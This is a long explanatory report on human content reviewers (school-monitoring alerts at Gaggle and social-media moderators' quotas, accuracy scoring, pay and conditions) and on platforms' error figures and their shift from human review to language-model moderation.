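An accurate alert can also do harm. At least six of the Vancouver documents may have revealed to school officials that a student was gay or transgender, or was struggling with gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Most staff in Durham had found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it. In such cases, the reviewer may have been right about the self-harm but unable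 to know how the family would react.

In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation under the state's Baker Act, which allows the authorities to order a mental health examination of someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. That is about one case for every seven alerts, a far higher share than would be expected if most alerts concerned jokes and homework.

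But these alerts are probably a selected group. Polk County has over 100,000 students, so 500 alerts in four years is a little over one a year for every 1,000 students. Nationally, for every 1,000 students in 2024–25, Gaggle sent about 80 alerts and made between four and five emergency calls. The safety programme may have heard only about the most serious cases, while principals and counsellors handled the rest. A hospitalisation shows that someone with legal authority was worried enough to act, partly because of the alert itself, so it doesn't prove that the reviewer was right. A civil rights lawyer told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic.

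A school's response may also leave less room for judgment than the review did. In August 2023 a 13-year-old at a Tennessee middle school that used Gaggle joked in a chat about killing Mexicans on Thursday, after friends had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. The police arrested her before the end of the morning, and she spent the night in a cell. Her mother blamed technology that picks up words regardless of context, but if Gaggle followed its usual procedure, two people had the chance to read the earlier teasing.

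Patterson said he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A principal who thought the message was a joke may have felt unable to say so. In a state with such a law, the reviewer may be the last person who feels free to decide that a message is harmless.

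Reviewers may have even less context when a student hasn't sent the message, because a draft has no reply from a friend that might reveal a joke. The writer may also have had second thoughts. Gaggle gives the example of an alert about a message on depression and self-harm that a student had typed into an AI chat but not submitted. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) discusses schools punishing students over email drafts written off campus.

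None of these records measures missed cases. A Vancouver counsellor said that Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students find ways around it once they know it is flagging them. Even when reviewers pass on a real case, the student still depends on how the school responds. Schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 alerts in 2023–24, including 168 for harassment. A federal investigation found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment.

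Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that school monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence. Comparing similar districts with and without monitoring could test whether it does, but would measure only the combined effect of the software, the reviewers and the schools' response.

### Pay and checks since 2022

Gaggle has raised contractors' pay since the interviews. *Remote Content Reviewer* (Durst, 2024) quotes an advertisement for contract reviewers at $15 an hour. Gaggle sought applicants with experience in education, crisis management or a related field, whereas the contractors in Keierleber's article had started with no experience in school safety, security or mental health. The contracts were still temporary and without benefits, and they either could end at any time or depended on the available work. If reviewers still handled 300 items an hour, they would earn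 5 cents per item.

No current figure for the quota or the number of contractors seems to be public. According to the advertisement, contractors must work "correctly and efficiently as defined by metrics provided by Gaggle", and they regularly see those metrics. Another advertisement from Gaggle has the same terms but gives no rate of pay. So the company still measures speed in some form, but the target may have changed.

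Gaggle advertises for second-level reviewers in its job posting *Operations Safety Analyst / Trust & Safety*. These employees must be able to make "quick and accurate decisions on repetitive work" and look at a screen for up to ten hours a day. They must meet quality and efficiency goals, and they also audit other people's decisions. Unlike the contractors, they receive health insurance, paid leave and a pension plan.

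Gaggle's *Protecting Students, Saving Lives* adds that supervisors review analysts' decisions and give feedback in real time. The head of the safety team had worked at the company for over 12 years after studying marketing. In 2021 supervisors had an average of five years' experience at Gaggle and had training from outside bodies such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Experienced managers may often judge better than new reviewers, but if they seldom learn how cases turned out, their experience can also make them more confident in mistakes they share.

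Recent reviews by workers suggest that some old complaints persist. In Glassdoor's *Solid place to work* (2026), an anonymous safety analyst praises the colleagues and the purpose of the job but objects to constant surveillance of analysts' decisions. The analyst also says that pay is below the market rate and that "most analysts have side hustles to survive". If that is true, second jobs are common even among the better-paid employees, though this doesn't show that they make anyone less accurate. One contractor writes that reviewers will soon be fired if their work is "not near perfect", while another says the work is easy and can be done at any time. These anonymous reviews are weak evidence, since nobody can check who wrote them and people with strong feelings are more likely to post.

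### Moving or removing the human step

In January 2026 Gaggle (2026) introduced AfterHours, a service in which its staff assess urgent alerts during nights, weekends and school holidays. If a student seems to be in immediate danger, Gaggle's crisis counsellors contact a parent, and the school learns of it on the next school day. This spares principals overnight calls, and it could save time when nobody at the school would have answered.

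It also takes a decision away from the people who know the student. A principal might have recognised the Jonah in the message as a fellow chess player. On a Saturday, the company's counsellor would have to rely on the chat and whatever the parent could explain. About a third of Gaggle's alerts in 2020–21 came outside 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., though AfterHours covers only urgent alerts in districts that choose it.

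In 2025 the Lawrence school district replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a tool that appears to use AI and no human reviewers, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle*. The superintendent said the change would save about $35,000 a year. Gaggle had cost the district $162,000 over three years, or $54,000 a year, so the saving would be almost two-thirds. Doing without reviewers may explain part of the saving, but the superintendent didn't say so.

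A district that drops human review must either accept more flags or use software that flags less. If under 3% of Gaggle's flags became alerts in Lawrence, as in the company's general figure, then the 1,200 alerts there came from more than 40,000 flags. No school could investigate that many in ten months. Without reviewers, the software therefore has to be much more precise or use a higher threshold, which misses more cases. Any remaining false alarms go straight to school staff, who have to review them. Staff know the students better than a contractor does, but they have other jobs, and by the time they review a flag, the student has already come to the school's attention.

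Comparing records from before and after the switch would be useful, but students had to go to court to get documents about the switch. Nine current and former students had sued the district in August 2025. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025), they allege that the monitoring amounts to illegal searches, removed students' artwork and intercepted messages asking teachers or counsellors for help. If the last claim is true, software meant to alert adults to struggling students sometimes stopped those students from reaching an adult.

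The district argued that the switch should end part of the case. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that the judge rejected this because the district had not otherwise "ceased or altered" the behaviour the students were challenging. She dismissed the claims of students who had already graduated but let the constitutional claims against the district continue. She also ordered the district to answer student journalists' requests for records about the new tool. The district had wanted almost $13,000 to process the requests, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) gives January 2027 as the date for a jury trial.

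Patterson presents Gaggle's reviewers as a selling point, writing in the company's *Founder Update* that many competitors are "racing to remove humans from the equation". Many of those competitors may never have had reviewers. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) searched GovSpend, a database of government purchases, and an index of education products, and found 14 companies that monitor students online. Ten reported using AI to flag students' activity, and only six reported having a team of people who review the flags. Twelve monitored students around the clock. Two offered a crisis response in which company staff could contact the police at their own discretion.

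The survey relied on the companies' own websites. Some companies might employ reviewers without advertising them, but it seems more likely that companies overstate human review, since it helps sell the product. "Human review" could also mean anything from a trained counsellor to a contractor with 12 seconds per item. The survey counted companies rather than students, so it doesn't show what share of monitored students have their flagged content reviewed by a person before it reaches the principal.

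## What social media reviewers report about quotas, scores and pay

Social media reviewers describe quotas and scores much like Gaggle's, but more of their pay often depends on them. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch surveyed people in Kenya who review content or label data for outsourcing firms for its report *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026). The firms' software tracks each worker's tasks completed per hour, accuracy, decision speed and idle time. These figures help determine bonuses, shifts, discipline and contract renewals.

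A former reviewer called Lilian spent months at a time "on the bench", meaning she had no work or pay but had to stay on call. Another worker, Lawrence, said his quota and accuracy target rose together, so he had to work faster and make fewer mistakes.

Aman, who comes from Tigray in Ethiopia, had to review posts about the war there. It was often unclear whether a post was hate speech or news, and he said these ambiguous flags lowered reviewers' scores and bonuses. Scoring hard and easy items the same way penalises reviewers who get more of the hard ones.

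Vivian, who worked for the same firm as Lilian, said that workers could lose a bonus for disagreeing with an automated quality assessment. AlgorithmWatch doesn't explain how these assessments work. If they compare a reviewer's decision with a classifier's, they reward reviewers for agreeing with the software they are supposed to check.

The survey reached workers through encrypted Telegram and WhatsApp groups. The article does not state the number of respondents or include replies from employers, so it is evidence that these practices exist but not of how common they are.

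### Pay, training and length of service

In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 current and former reviewers from 12 African countries and interviewed 15 of them. Nearly all of the 134 had worked on TikTok or Meta's platforms. Reviewers in online groups for the job helped circulate the study's flyers, and each respondent received $15.

Just over half of the respondents had done the work for less than two years, and 15% had done it for more than three. This suggests that many reviewers have little time to become experienced, though it isn't a turnover rate, because some respondents were still in the job. Some job advertisements mentioned "customer service" or "translation", and several people learned what the work was only when training began. One said that the training videos were milder than those they saw on the job.

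Bonuses can make up a large part of reviewers' pay. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* draws on a survey of 206 reviewers worldwide and interviews with over 40 in six countries. Many of those interviewed said productivity bonuses provided up to half of their income. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the labour rights organisation Equidem, is based on interviews with 113 reviewers and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. According to Altiorem's summary of it, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, bonuses could reach 70% of pay, and one worker in Ghana put his at 72%.

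Teleperformance, the outsourcing firm that employs Meta's reviewers in Ghana, said their base pay was more than double the minimum wage, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media moderators' lives are getting worse* (2025). Meta said its contracts require outsourcing firms to pay above the local industry standard. Neither reply contradicts the workers' accounts, since base pay can be twice a low minimum wage and still be the smaller part of someone's income.

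Low pay also occurs in richer countries. For *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 TikTok workers in London, with support from a trade union. They earned £23,000 to £25,000 a year, at least £3,860 below the London Living Wage, a voluntary benchmark based on living costs. One had received two weeks of training, mostly about policy.

The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a union-backed survey of 160 people in the United States who help train and test AI systems, a job related to social media review. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half thought it was often too short for accurate work.

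### How a reviewer gets a score

*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) is an older account, but it gives the most detail about how an outsourcing firm produces a quality score. Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, which reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts in Phoenix, Arizona. One, whom Newton calls Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week. He had no formal item quota, but managers asked him to explain if his daily count fell from around 400 into the 200s.

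Each week Facebook picked 50 or 60 of Miguel's decisions at random. A checker at Cognizant, who earned $1 an hour more than he did, then reviewed the same posts. Miguel had to choose both the right action and the right reason, so he lost a point if he correctly removed a post but cited the wrong rule. Facebook staff rechecked some of the checker's decisions, and the score combined these judgments.

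If the checker marked him wrong, Miguel could appeal, but he needed approval from a "subject matter expert", another contractor, and then had to persuade the checker. The accuracy target was 95%, and anyone below it risked losing their job. Cognizant first offered coaching and a remedial programme, but three former reviewers said these were often a pretext for pushing people out. Reviewers could make a final appeal to Facebook, which sometimes replied only after Cognizant had fired them.

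With so few decisions in the sample, a reviewer's score depends heavily on luck. If each week's score were based on 55 decisions, a third mistake would take a reviewer below 95%. The table shows how often this would happen at different long-run rates of agreement with the checker.

| Long-run agreement with the checker | Chance of scoring below 95% in a given week |
|---|---|
| 92% | 83% |
| 95% | 52% |
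| 97% | 23% |
| 99% | 2% |

Cognizant's overall score was about 92% when Newton wrote, and the site had never stayed at the 95% target for long. A typical reviewer would therefore have missed the target in most weeks, and even a clearly better reviewer would have missed it about once a month.

The sample is also too small to show whether a reviewer catches rare threats. If 1% of the posts Miguel reviewed were serious threats, more than half of his weekly samples would contain none.

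Each disputed point was worth almost two percentage points, so reviewers had good reason to argue for it. Cognizant banned them from lobbying checkers, but two former checkers said reviewers did so regularly. One of them, Randy, said that reviewers confronted him in the car park five or six times in a year, and he began carrying a gun to work. A frightened checker may give points back, which raises scores without making any decision more accurate. Cognizant said it would investigate the safety problems.

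In the London interviews, held before TikTok's layoffs there in August 2025, workers described a similar system with a lower threshold. When people disagree about a post, a quality analyst settles it. A worker called Julius said that disagreements had begun to go to analysts automatically, and that reviewers and analysts then spent a long time arguing over who was right. He also said that TikTok puts reviewers on an improvement plan if they score below 90% at least three times in a row, and he described the plan as a way of getting rid of them.

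Requiring three low scores is fairer than judging people on one. If TikTok also checked 55 decisions at a time, a reviewer with a long-run rate of 92% would score below 90% on about 28% of checks, but would have only about a 2% chance of doing so on three given checks in a row. Bonuses seem to depend on much smaller differences. Julius said that a colleague who did 0.2% better could get a bonus that he didn't. If he meant accuracy, that gap is mostly chance, because two equally good reviewers would usually differ by more, even with 5,000 checked decisions each.

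### Guessing what the checker will say

A score like this can work reasonably well if the reviewer and the checker apply the same clear rule, but at Cognizant the rules kept changing. Facebook usually updated its official policy every other Wednesday and issued further guidance almost daily. In January 2019, for example, it told reviewers to allow "I hate all men" if the writer had just been through a break-up. A reviewer who missed that update could not have worked out the exception by reading carefully.

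Reviewers received much of their guidance through an internal news feed that did not show posts in chronological order. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top. After the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, managers told reviewers to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. A reviewer who had seen only one of these instructions could lose a point for following it.

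Other rules came from inside Cognizant. Facebook's standards didn't explicitly cover erotic choking, so a team leader reportedly decided to allow such images unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Reviewers could have asked Facebook what it wanted, but everyone Newton asked said managers discouraged such questions, apparently for fear of annoying the client.

In these conditions, reviewers protect their scores by learning which version of the rule the checker uses, as the theory of yes-men predicts. Miguel pointed out that if he and the checker both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as correct in his score.

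More recently, a reviewer in Colombia told UNI Global Union that the quality standard "changes every month". *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which quality analysts' opinions carried more weight than reviewers', even when the reviewers had relevant knowledge.

A London worker called Khalid said that before TikTok hired native speakers, people who knew little of any language except Portuguese used translation tools to review posts in his language. If such a person checked a native speaker's work, the native speaker could lose points for understanding a threat or joke that the translation had missed, though Khalid did not say whether this ever happened.

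Software may make scores harder to contest. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a study for the German development agency GIZ based on more than 35 expert interviews, warns that workers may have nobody to appeal to when software replaces supervisors. At one firm that still had supervisors, a worker under strain was able to ask for less work.

### Faster videos, blurred images and numbness

TikTok's first target for reviewers in London was 1,000 videos a day, or about 29 seconds each over eight hours. It later raised the target to 172 an hour, or 21 seconds each. Reviewers have to watch each video to the end and mostly do so at double speed. At that speed, a 42-second video takes the full 21 seconds, leaving no time to think about it or look up a rule. A reviewer in Tunisia told UNI Global Union that daily targets there had more than doubled within a year.

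Altiorem's summary of Equidem's interviews gives 7 to 12 seconds per case and 700 to 1,000 cases per shift, but even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each take only three hours and 20 minutes. The shortest times may therefore apply only to some queues, or reviewers may spend much of a shift waiting or on breaks.

Some reviewers have to look busy even when there is nothing to review. Bogale, a TikTok reviewer whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed, described finishing an hour's available videos and then refreshing an empty queue to keep up his "utilization rate", the share of time he spent using the system. In London, going to the toilet or attending a wellness session lowers that rate, which gives reviewers a reason to keep working when they need a break after a disturbing video.

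Scores can also discourage reviewers from protecting themselves. Some platforms offer tools that blur violent images or turn part of them grey. Zeyneb, a former TikTok reviewer, told Abdelkadir and colleagues that with the image obscured "you're going to miss a violation" and lose accuracy. Workers told UNI Global Union that they often left the blurring off for the same reason. Neither study compared decisions made with and without blurring.

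Several reviewers say they have become numb. One in Türkiye told UNI Global Union that they now reacted the same way to watching someone eat and watching someone cut their own arms. Luke, in London, found himself comparing each violent death with worse ones he had seen. These accounts suggest that repetition makes some reviewers less easily alarmed. The experiments on repeated headlines could not test this.

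Numbness may not affect every decision. A reviewer who feels nothing can still recognise a beheading and apply the rule against it. Numbness is riskier when the reviewer must judge how serious or credible an item is, because a threat may seem minor compared with what they saw that morning. Nobody seems to have measured whether numb reviewers dismiss more of these items.

In Phoenix, one former reviewer said he had used marijuana at work almost every day to cope, and another said colleagues researched conspiracy theories when they should have been reviewing. Both habits could plausibly cause mistakes, but Newton had no error rates to compare.

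Most of the former reviewers Newton interviewed had left after about a year. Persuading people to stay longer might improve their skill but harm their health. In the survey by Abdelkadir and colleagues, well-being scores, on a scale from 7 to 35, were about 1.5 points lower for each step up in length of service, roughly a year, after allowing for other differences. The survey can't show whether longer service caused the lower scores, or distinguish committed reviewers from those who feel stuck, such as migrants whose expired work permits make it hard to go home.

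### Who can speak, and who does

Secrecy affects nearly all of this evidence. *Behind the Screen* (Roberts, 2014), an early interview study, found that employers kept the work secret to protect their brands. Everyone Newton interviewed at Cognizant had signed a non-disclosure agreement. According to TBIJ, Meta's reviewers in Ghana could not even tell their families whom they worked for. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited no current Meta reviewers because the company might have been watching them closely, so their results for Meta come entirely from former reviewers.

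Cognizant's non-disclosure agreements were supposed to protect reviewers from angry users and keep reviewers from leaking users' personal information. But such agreements also prevent outsiders from checking how companies treat their workers. Tighanimine and colleagues, several of whom belong to a union for African reviewers, partly got around this by using European data protection law to request workers' files from outsourcing firms. They obtained contracts and non-disclosure agreements that the workers had never received. Documents like these can show what a contract promised without relying on anyone's memory.

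Unhappy workers are probably more likely to join a reviewers' group or answer a union's survey. But current reviewers who fear losing a bonus or a work permit may keep quiet about problems. Nobody knows which of these opposing biases is stronger.

The accounts that companies arrange are selective too. When Facebook invited Newton to Phoenix, five reviewers who had volunteered to speak told him, with their boss sitting beside them, that they felt safe and supported. One said that most of the posts he saw were very mild. A Facebook spokeswoman said that the complaints did not reflect most contractors' everyday experience.

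The accounts are most convincing about how firms organise the work. People in different countries, at different firms and up to seven years apart describe the same combination of speed targets, checks on a sample of decisions, and penalties. A Facebook manager also confirmed to Newton that Cognizant tracked when reviewers left their desks. But the accounts can't show how often reviewers make mistakes, because the scores that reviewers see measure only agreement.

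### Unequal pay in Barcelona

In 2025 the Canadian outsourcing firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona, where it had reviewed content for Meta since 2018. The main unions had agreed to the terms. A smaller union, FIST, says the layoffs were retaliation against workers who had gone to court over pay and mental health. It wants the Catalan High Court to cancel the layoffs.

Catalan News' *Catalan High Court hears case over mass layoffs of Meta contractors* (2026) reports that employees who worked in southern European languages earned less than those who worked in northern ones, which is the subject of the pay claims. FIST says that more than 1,200 claims, over pay and other matters, were pending before the layoffs. It estimates that a ruling in its favour could cost over €90 million, or about €44,000 for each person laid off.

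The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that the companies' lawyers said the layoffs were economic, because Meta had ended the contract. Meta's lawyer called its relationship with the Telus subsidiary "purely commercial". FIST replies that Telus still offers such services elsewhere in Europe and has moved the work to Austria, Germany and Slovakia.

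The case concerns employment rights, so the court doesn't have to decide whether unequal pay affected anyone's decisions. The site's records might help answer that question, because people on different pay did similar work for the same client. But simply comparing Spanish and Dutch reviewers' scores would not be enough, because the posts, classifiers and checkers also differed by language. Northern European speakers may also have had better-paid alternatives in Barcelona, which would affect who applied and who stayed.

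In November 2026 the court paused its ruling and asked Meta for a complete, translated copy of its contract with the subcontractor, according to Barna News' *Court seeks Meta contract after Barcelona job cuts* (2026). UNI Global Union says platforms largely determine the performance metrics their subcontractors use, as Facebook did when it set Cognizant's 95% target. If the Barcelona contract specifies quotas, accuracy targets or penalties, it could show how much Meta controlled these reviewers' work.

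## Platforms' figures on errors, and the replacement of reviewers by AI

Outsourcing firms rarely publish their quality scores, so outsiders have to rely on what platforms disclose about mistakes. Some Reddit discussion groups disclose more than most platforms by publishing a log of every decision to approve or remove a comment.

### Disputed decisions on Reddit

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 4.3 million such decisions from 24 groups over five years. Unpaid volunteers run these groups, with help from bots that remove comments automatically. The volunteers have no bonuses or employer-set quotas, so the data give some idea of how reviewers disagree without those pressures.

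The researchers call a case disputed if at least two moderators, including bots, took opposite actions on the same item, and they treat the last action as correct. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of actions. The paper describes this as one case in seven, but the share of cases is smaller, because every disputed case contains at least two actions and most other cases contain only one. At most 289,000 of the 3.7 million items in the log, or about 8%, are disputed by this definition.

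In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. The paper also gives 46% as the share of disputes that include a bot, but that is probably the bots' share of individual actions, since a typical dispute contains one action by a bot and one by a person. Only 8% of disputes, or at most 0.6% of all items, began and ended with a person.

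The volunteers weren't necessarily right 99.4% of the time, because the log shows a second opinion only when someone acts on it. Many comments probably had only one human reader or none, so a low number of disputes can mean that nobody checked. In some political groups, a filter removed comments in which people called themselves idiots, and the volunteers rarely reversed the removals.

The bots' mistakes were often crude. One group's filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the list it used to enforce a ban on transgender topics included the letters "tren". When a bot made the first decision in a dispute, that decision was removal 95% of the time, compared with 31% when a person made it.

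The log contains usable reasons for only about 594,000 items. Among these, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, while suicide accounted for 1.5% of disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones. Volunteers seldom disagreed about spam or the length of a title. As with the message about Jonah, whether a comment is trolling depends on what the writer meant, which the comment alone often doesn't show.

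Volunteers who reversed another moderator's decision had, on average, been moderators for 51 days longer than the colleague they overruled. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experts correct less experienced colleagues. It could also mean that newcomers don't dare to overrule their seniors. A method that treats the last action as correct can't distinguish between these explanations.

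Alipour and colleagues also asked six language models to decide 24,000 of the cases, half of them disputed. On a scale where tossing a coin would score about 0.5, the best model scored 0.61 on cases that people had decided without dispute and 0.51 on those they had disputed. The researchers suggest that better models may not help much, because the disputed texts are themselves ambiguous.

But the models saw only the comment and a description of the group and its rules, not the surrounding conversation. Anyone would struggle to judge the chess message without that conversation. About 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had acted on a whole thread, so some of the "correct" answers may have had little to do with the comment's words. All six models, which included GPT-5 Mini and a version of Llama, are also well behind the best models of late 2026. The test is better evidence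 that single comments often lack the necessary context than that AI can't judge hard cases.

The groups chose to publish their logs, and most discuss politics or other controversial subjects, so they may dispute more decisions than other groups do. The data end in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

### What platforms count as an error

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report twice a year on their removals and review staff. Many reports also give an accuracy or error rate, but the meaning of "error" varies.

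TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023) defined the error rate as the share of videos and ads that TikTok restored after an appeal, and gave a rate of about 6% for automated decisions. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, without defining accuracy. Social Media Today reports that, for the second half, TikTok said 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". If the last two figures measure the same thing, the error rate tripled within a year, from 0.8% to 2.4%.

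A small change in how a platform defines its error rate can greatly change the figure. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 videos, users appeal 100 of the removals, and the platform restores six. The error rate is 6% of appeals but only 0.6% of removals. Neither figure includes wrongful removals that nobody appealed, or harmful videos that stayed up. Both also fall if the platform makes appeals harder or rejects more of them.

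Meta divides its wrongful removals by a much larger number, the count of all items posted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter. If people posted 200 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed nearly 200 million. Most of the 200 billion would be posts such as holiday photos and birthday wishes that no classifier would flag, so the percentage is a poor measure of how often Meta's removals are correct.

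*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports a far higher rate, based on the European Commission's count. Over two years, platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through the platforms' own complaint systems. Users are more likely to contest decisions that seem wrong to them, so the error rate across all decisions is probably lower. But the platforms judged these complaints themselves, and may have upheld some decisions that were wrong.

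Users can also take a dispute to an outside body. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre's reviewers "overturn" a decision if they think the platform misapplied its own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default, even if its reviewers haven't seen the post.

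One revision in Meta's reports is more informative about reviewers than any of these rates. Meta estimates how common each kind of violation is by having people label samples of content. In late 2025, its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to reviewers labelling the samples differently after better training and changes to how they work. If the new labels are right, reviewers had been missing about a third of the violations, even in a category that platforms consider fairly easy. The training may instead have taught them to read the rule more broadly.

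### Fewer reviewers for more users

TikTok had 6,354 reviewers for the European Union in the first half of 2024 and 5,807 that December, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, Social Media Today reports. That was 64 more than six months earlier, but 41% fewer than in the first half of 2024. Its EU audience grew from 159 million at the end of 2024 to 189 million, so the number of users per reviewer rose from about 27,000 to about 51,000.

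The totals can also hide gaps in language coverage. Kroet (2024) reports in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that in the first half of 2024, TikTok employed fewer reviewers for English, French and German and more with no assigned language. It had none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. A reviewer who can't read a post can recognise nudity in it, but not a threat or a joke.

Outsiders can't easily check whether reviewers or software make more mistakes in some languages than in others. *Trading nuance for scale* examined 439 million decisions by eight large platforms in the EU's public database, which didn't record the language of the content. Software had made the vast majority of those decisions. The Digital Services Act sets no minimum number of reviewers, as Virkkunen (2025) confirmed in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*.

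X also halved its number of EU reviewers between 2023 and 2025, to 1,486. TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds of reviewers in London, Elton reports. The company said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using better technology.

Meta said in a quarterly report in spring 2025 that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were beginning to outperform humans "for select policy areas" (quoted in WYSU, 2025). In March 2026 it announced that it would use such systems across its apps once they consistently did better than its current methods. Meta said that in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

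By June, language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to the Financial Times. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% by the end of the year for some types of content, according to a summary of the newspaper's report in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Some coverage didn't mention that the target applied only to some types of content, and the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, wrongly presents the figure as a share of staff instead of work. The Financial Times expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year, while Meta said its reason was quality.

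### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes than whom?

Meta's main evidence is its November 2026 statement that, on average, its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more actual violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). These gains are much smaller than the one Meta announced in March for sexual solicitation, so the March announcement probably featured some of the best results.

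Meta employees, however, told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. They also said that users now find it harder to get such mistakes fixed. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one employee describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

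The employees and the averages could both be right. Suppose that 90% of mistakes used to occur in major languages, where the new systems make 20% fewer, and 10% in smaller languages, where they make 50% more. The total still falls by 13%:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87

Someone who works on a smaller language would see the system getting worse. But employees hear mainly about failures, because nobody contacts them about posts the AI judged correctly. The anonymous accounts include no figures, so they can't show whether wrongful removals have become more common overall.

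In its statement, Meta doesn't specify which humans it tested or how long they had for each item. In the earlier example, a careful reviewer escalated 90 of 100 real threats and a hurried one only 70. If the humans in Meta's test performed like the hurried reviewer, an AI that found 10% more threats would find 77. It would still miss 23, more than twice as many as the 10 the careful reviewer missed.

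People, too, can make fewer mistakes if they have more time. In Sultan and colleagues' experiment, people without a six-second limit made about 10% fewer mistakes than people with one. This reduction is close to the 13% that Meta reports for its AI, although the participants were volunteers judging headlines, not professional reviewers.

For Meta, the relevant comparison may be between AI and reviewers as they work now, since it has to choose between systems it is willing to pay for. Roblox, a gaming platform, similarly says it deploys AI only when the AI clearly outperforms "humans at scale". Regulators and users have reason to also ask how AI compares with reviewers who have enough time and know the language.

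The result also depends on who decided which answers were mistakes. If Meta used a second ordinary reviewer's opinion as the standard, the test would favour AI, because its models learn from reviewers' past decisions, as The Decoder notes. A model that had learned the habits most reviewers share could agree with the second reviewer more often than a colleague with better judgment would. The result would be stronger evidence if specialists judged the answers without knowing who had given them. Meta also says it will use AI to help measure how common violations are, so in future AI may influence both the decisions and the figures used to judge them.

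A better test would give the same random sample of posts to the AI, to reviewers on their usual quota and to reviewers with no quota. Meta could then publish figures on wrongful removals and missed violations separately for each language. Current models can read a long conversation in seconds, so they may well beat hurried reviewers on many kinds of content, but the averages don't show where the models still do worse.

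Bloomberg interviewed 13 reviewers who worked with AI tools in 2025, and all but one said that the tools made their work harder. The article also ran in The Star as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said that the AI's suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time and that "we don't even look at them". Reviewers who ignore every suggestion avoid automation bias but lose the benefit of the good ones.

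A TikTok reviewer whom the article calls Kevin put the software's failure rate at up to 70%. In a video shot inside a car, it pointed to the low fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which showed 200 kilometres an hour. Correcting the error took time he could have spent on urgent items. Michael Nkoko, who used to work for a Meta contractor, said that senseless removals by AI led to a large number of appeals, while his daily quota stayed the same.

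These are estimates from memory by people who feared the tools would replace them. They also concern a different task from the one in Meta's test, since software can point to the wrong part of a video and still be right that the video breaks a rule. The interviews don't refute Meta's figures for 2026, but they show that adding AI to a reviewer's job can increase the work, particularly if managers don't adjust the quota.

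### The items left for people

AI has taken over some kinds of review more than others. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists the posts that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, before the newest systems arrived.

| Rule broken | Posts removed | Share removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
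| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,042 | 68% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |
| All removals, including other rules | 23,800,120 | 81% |

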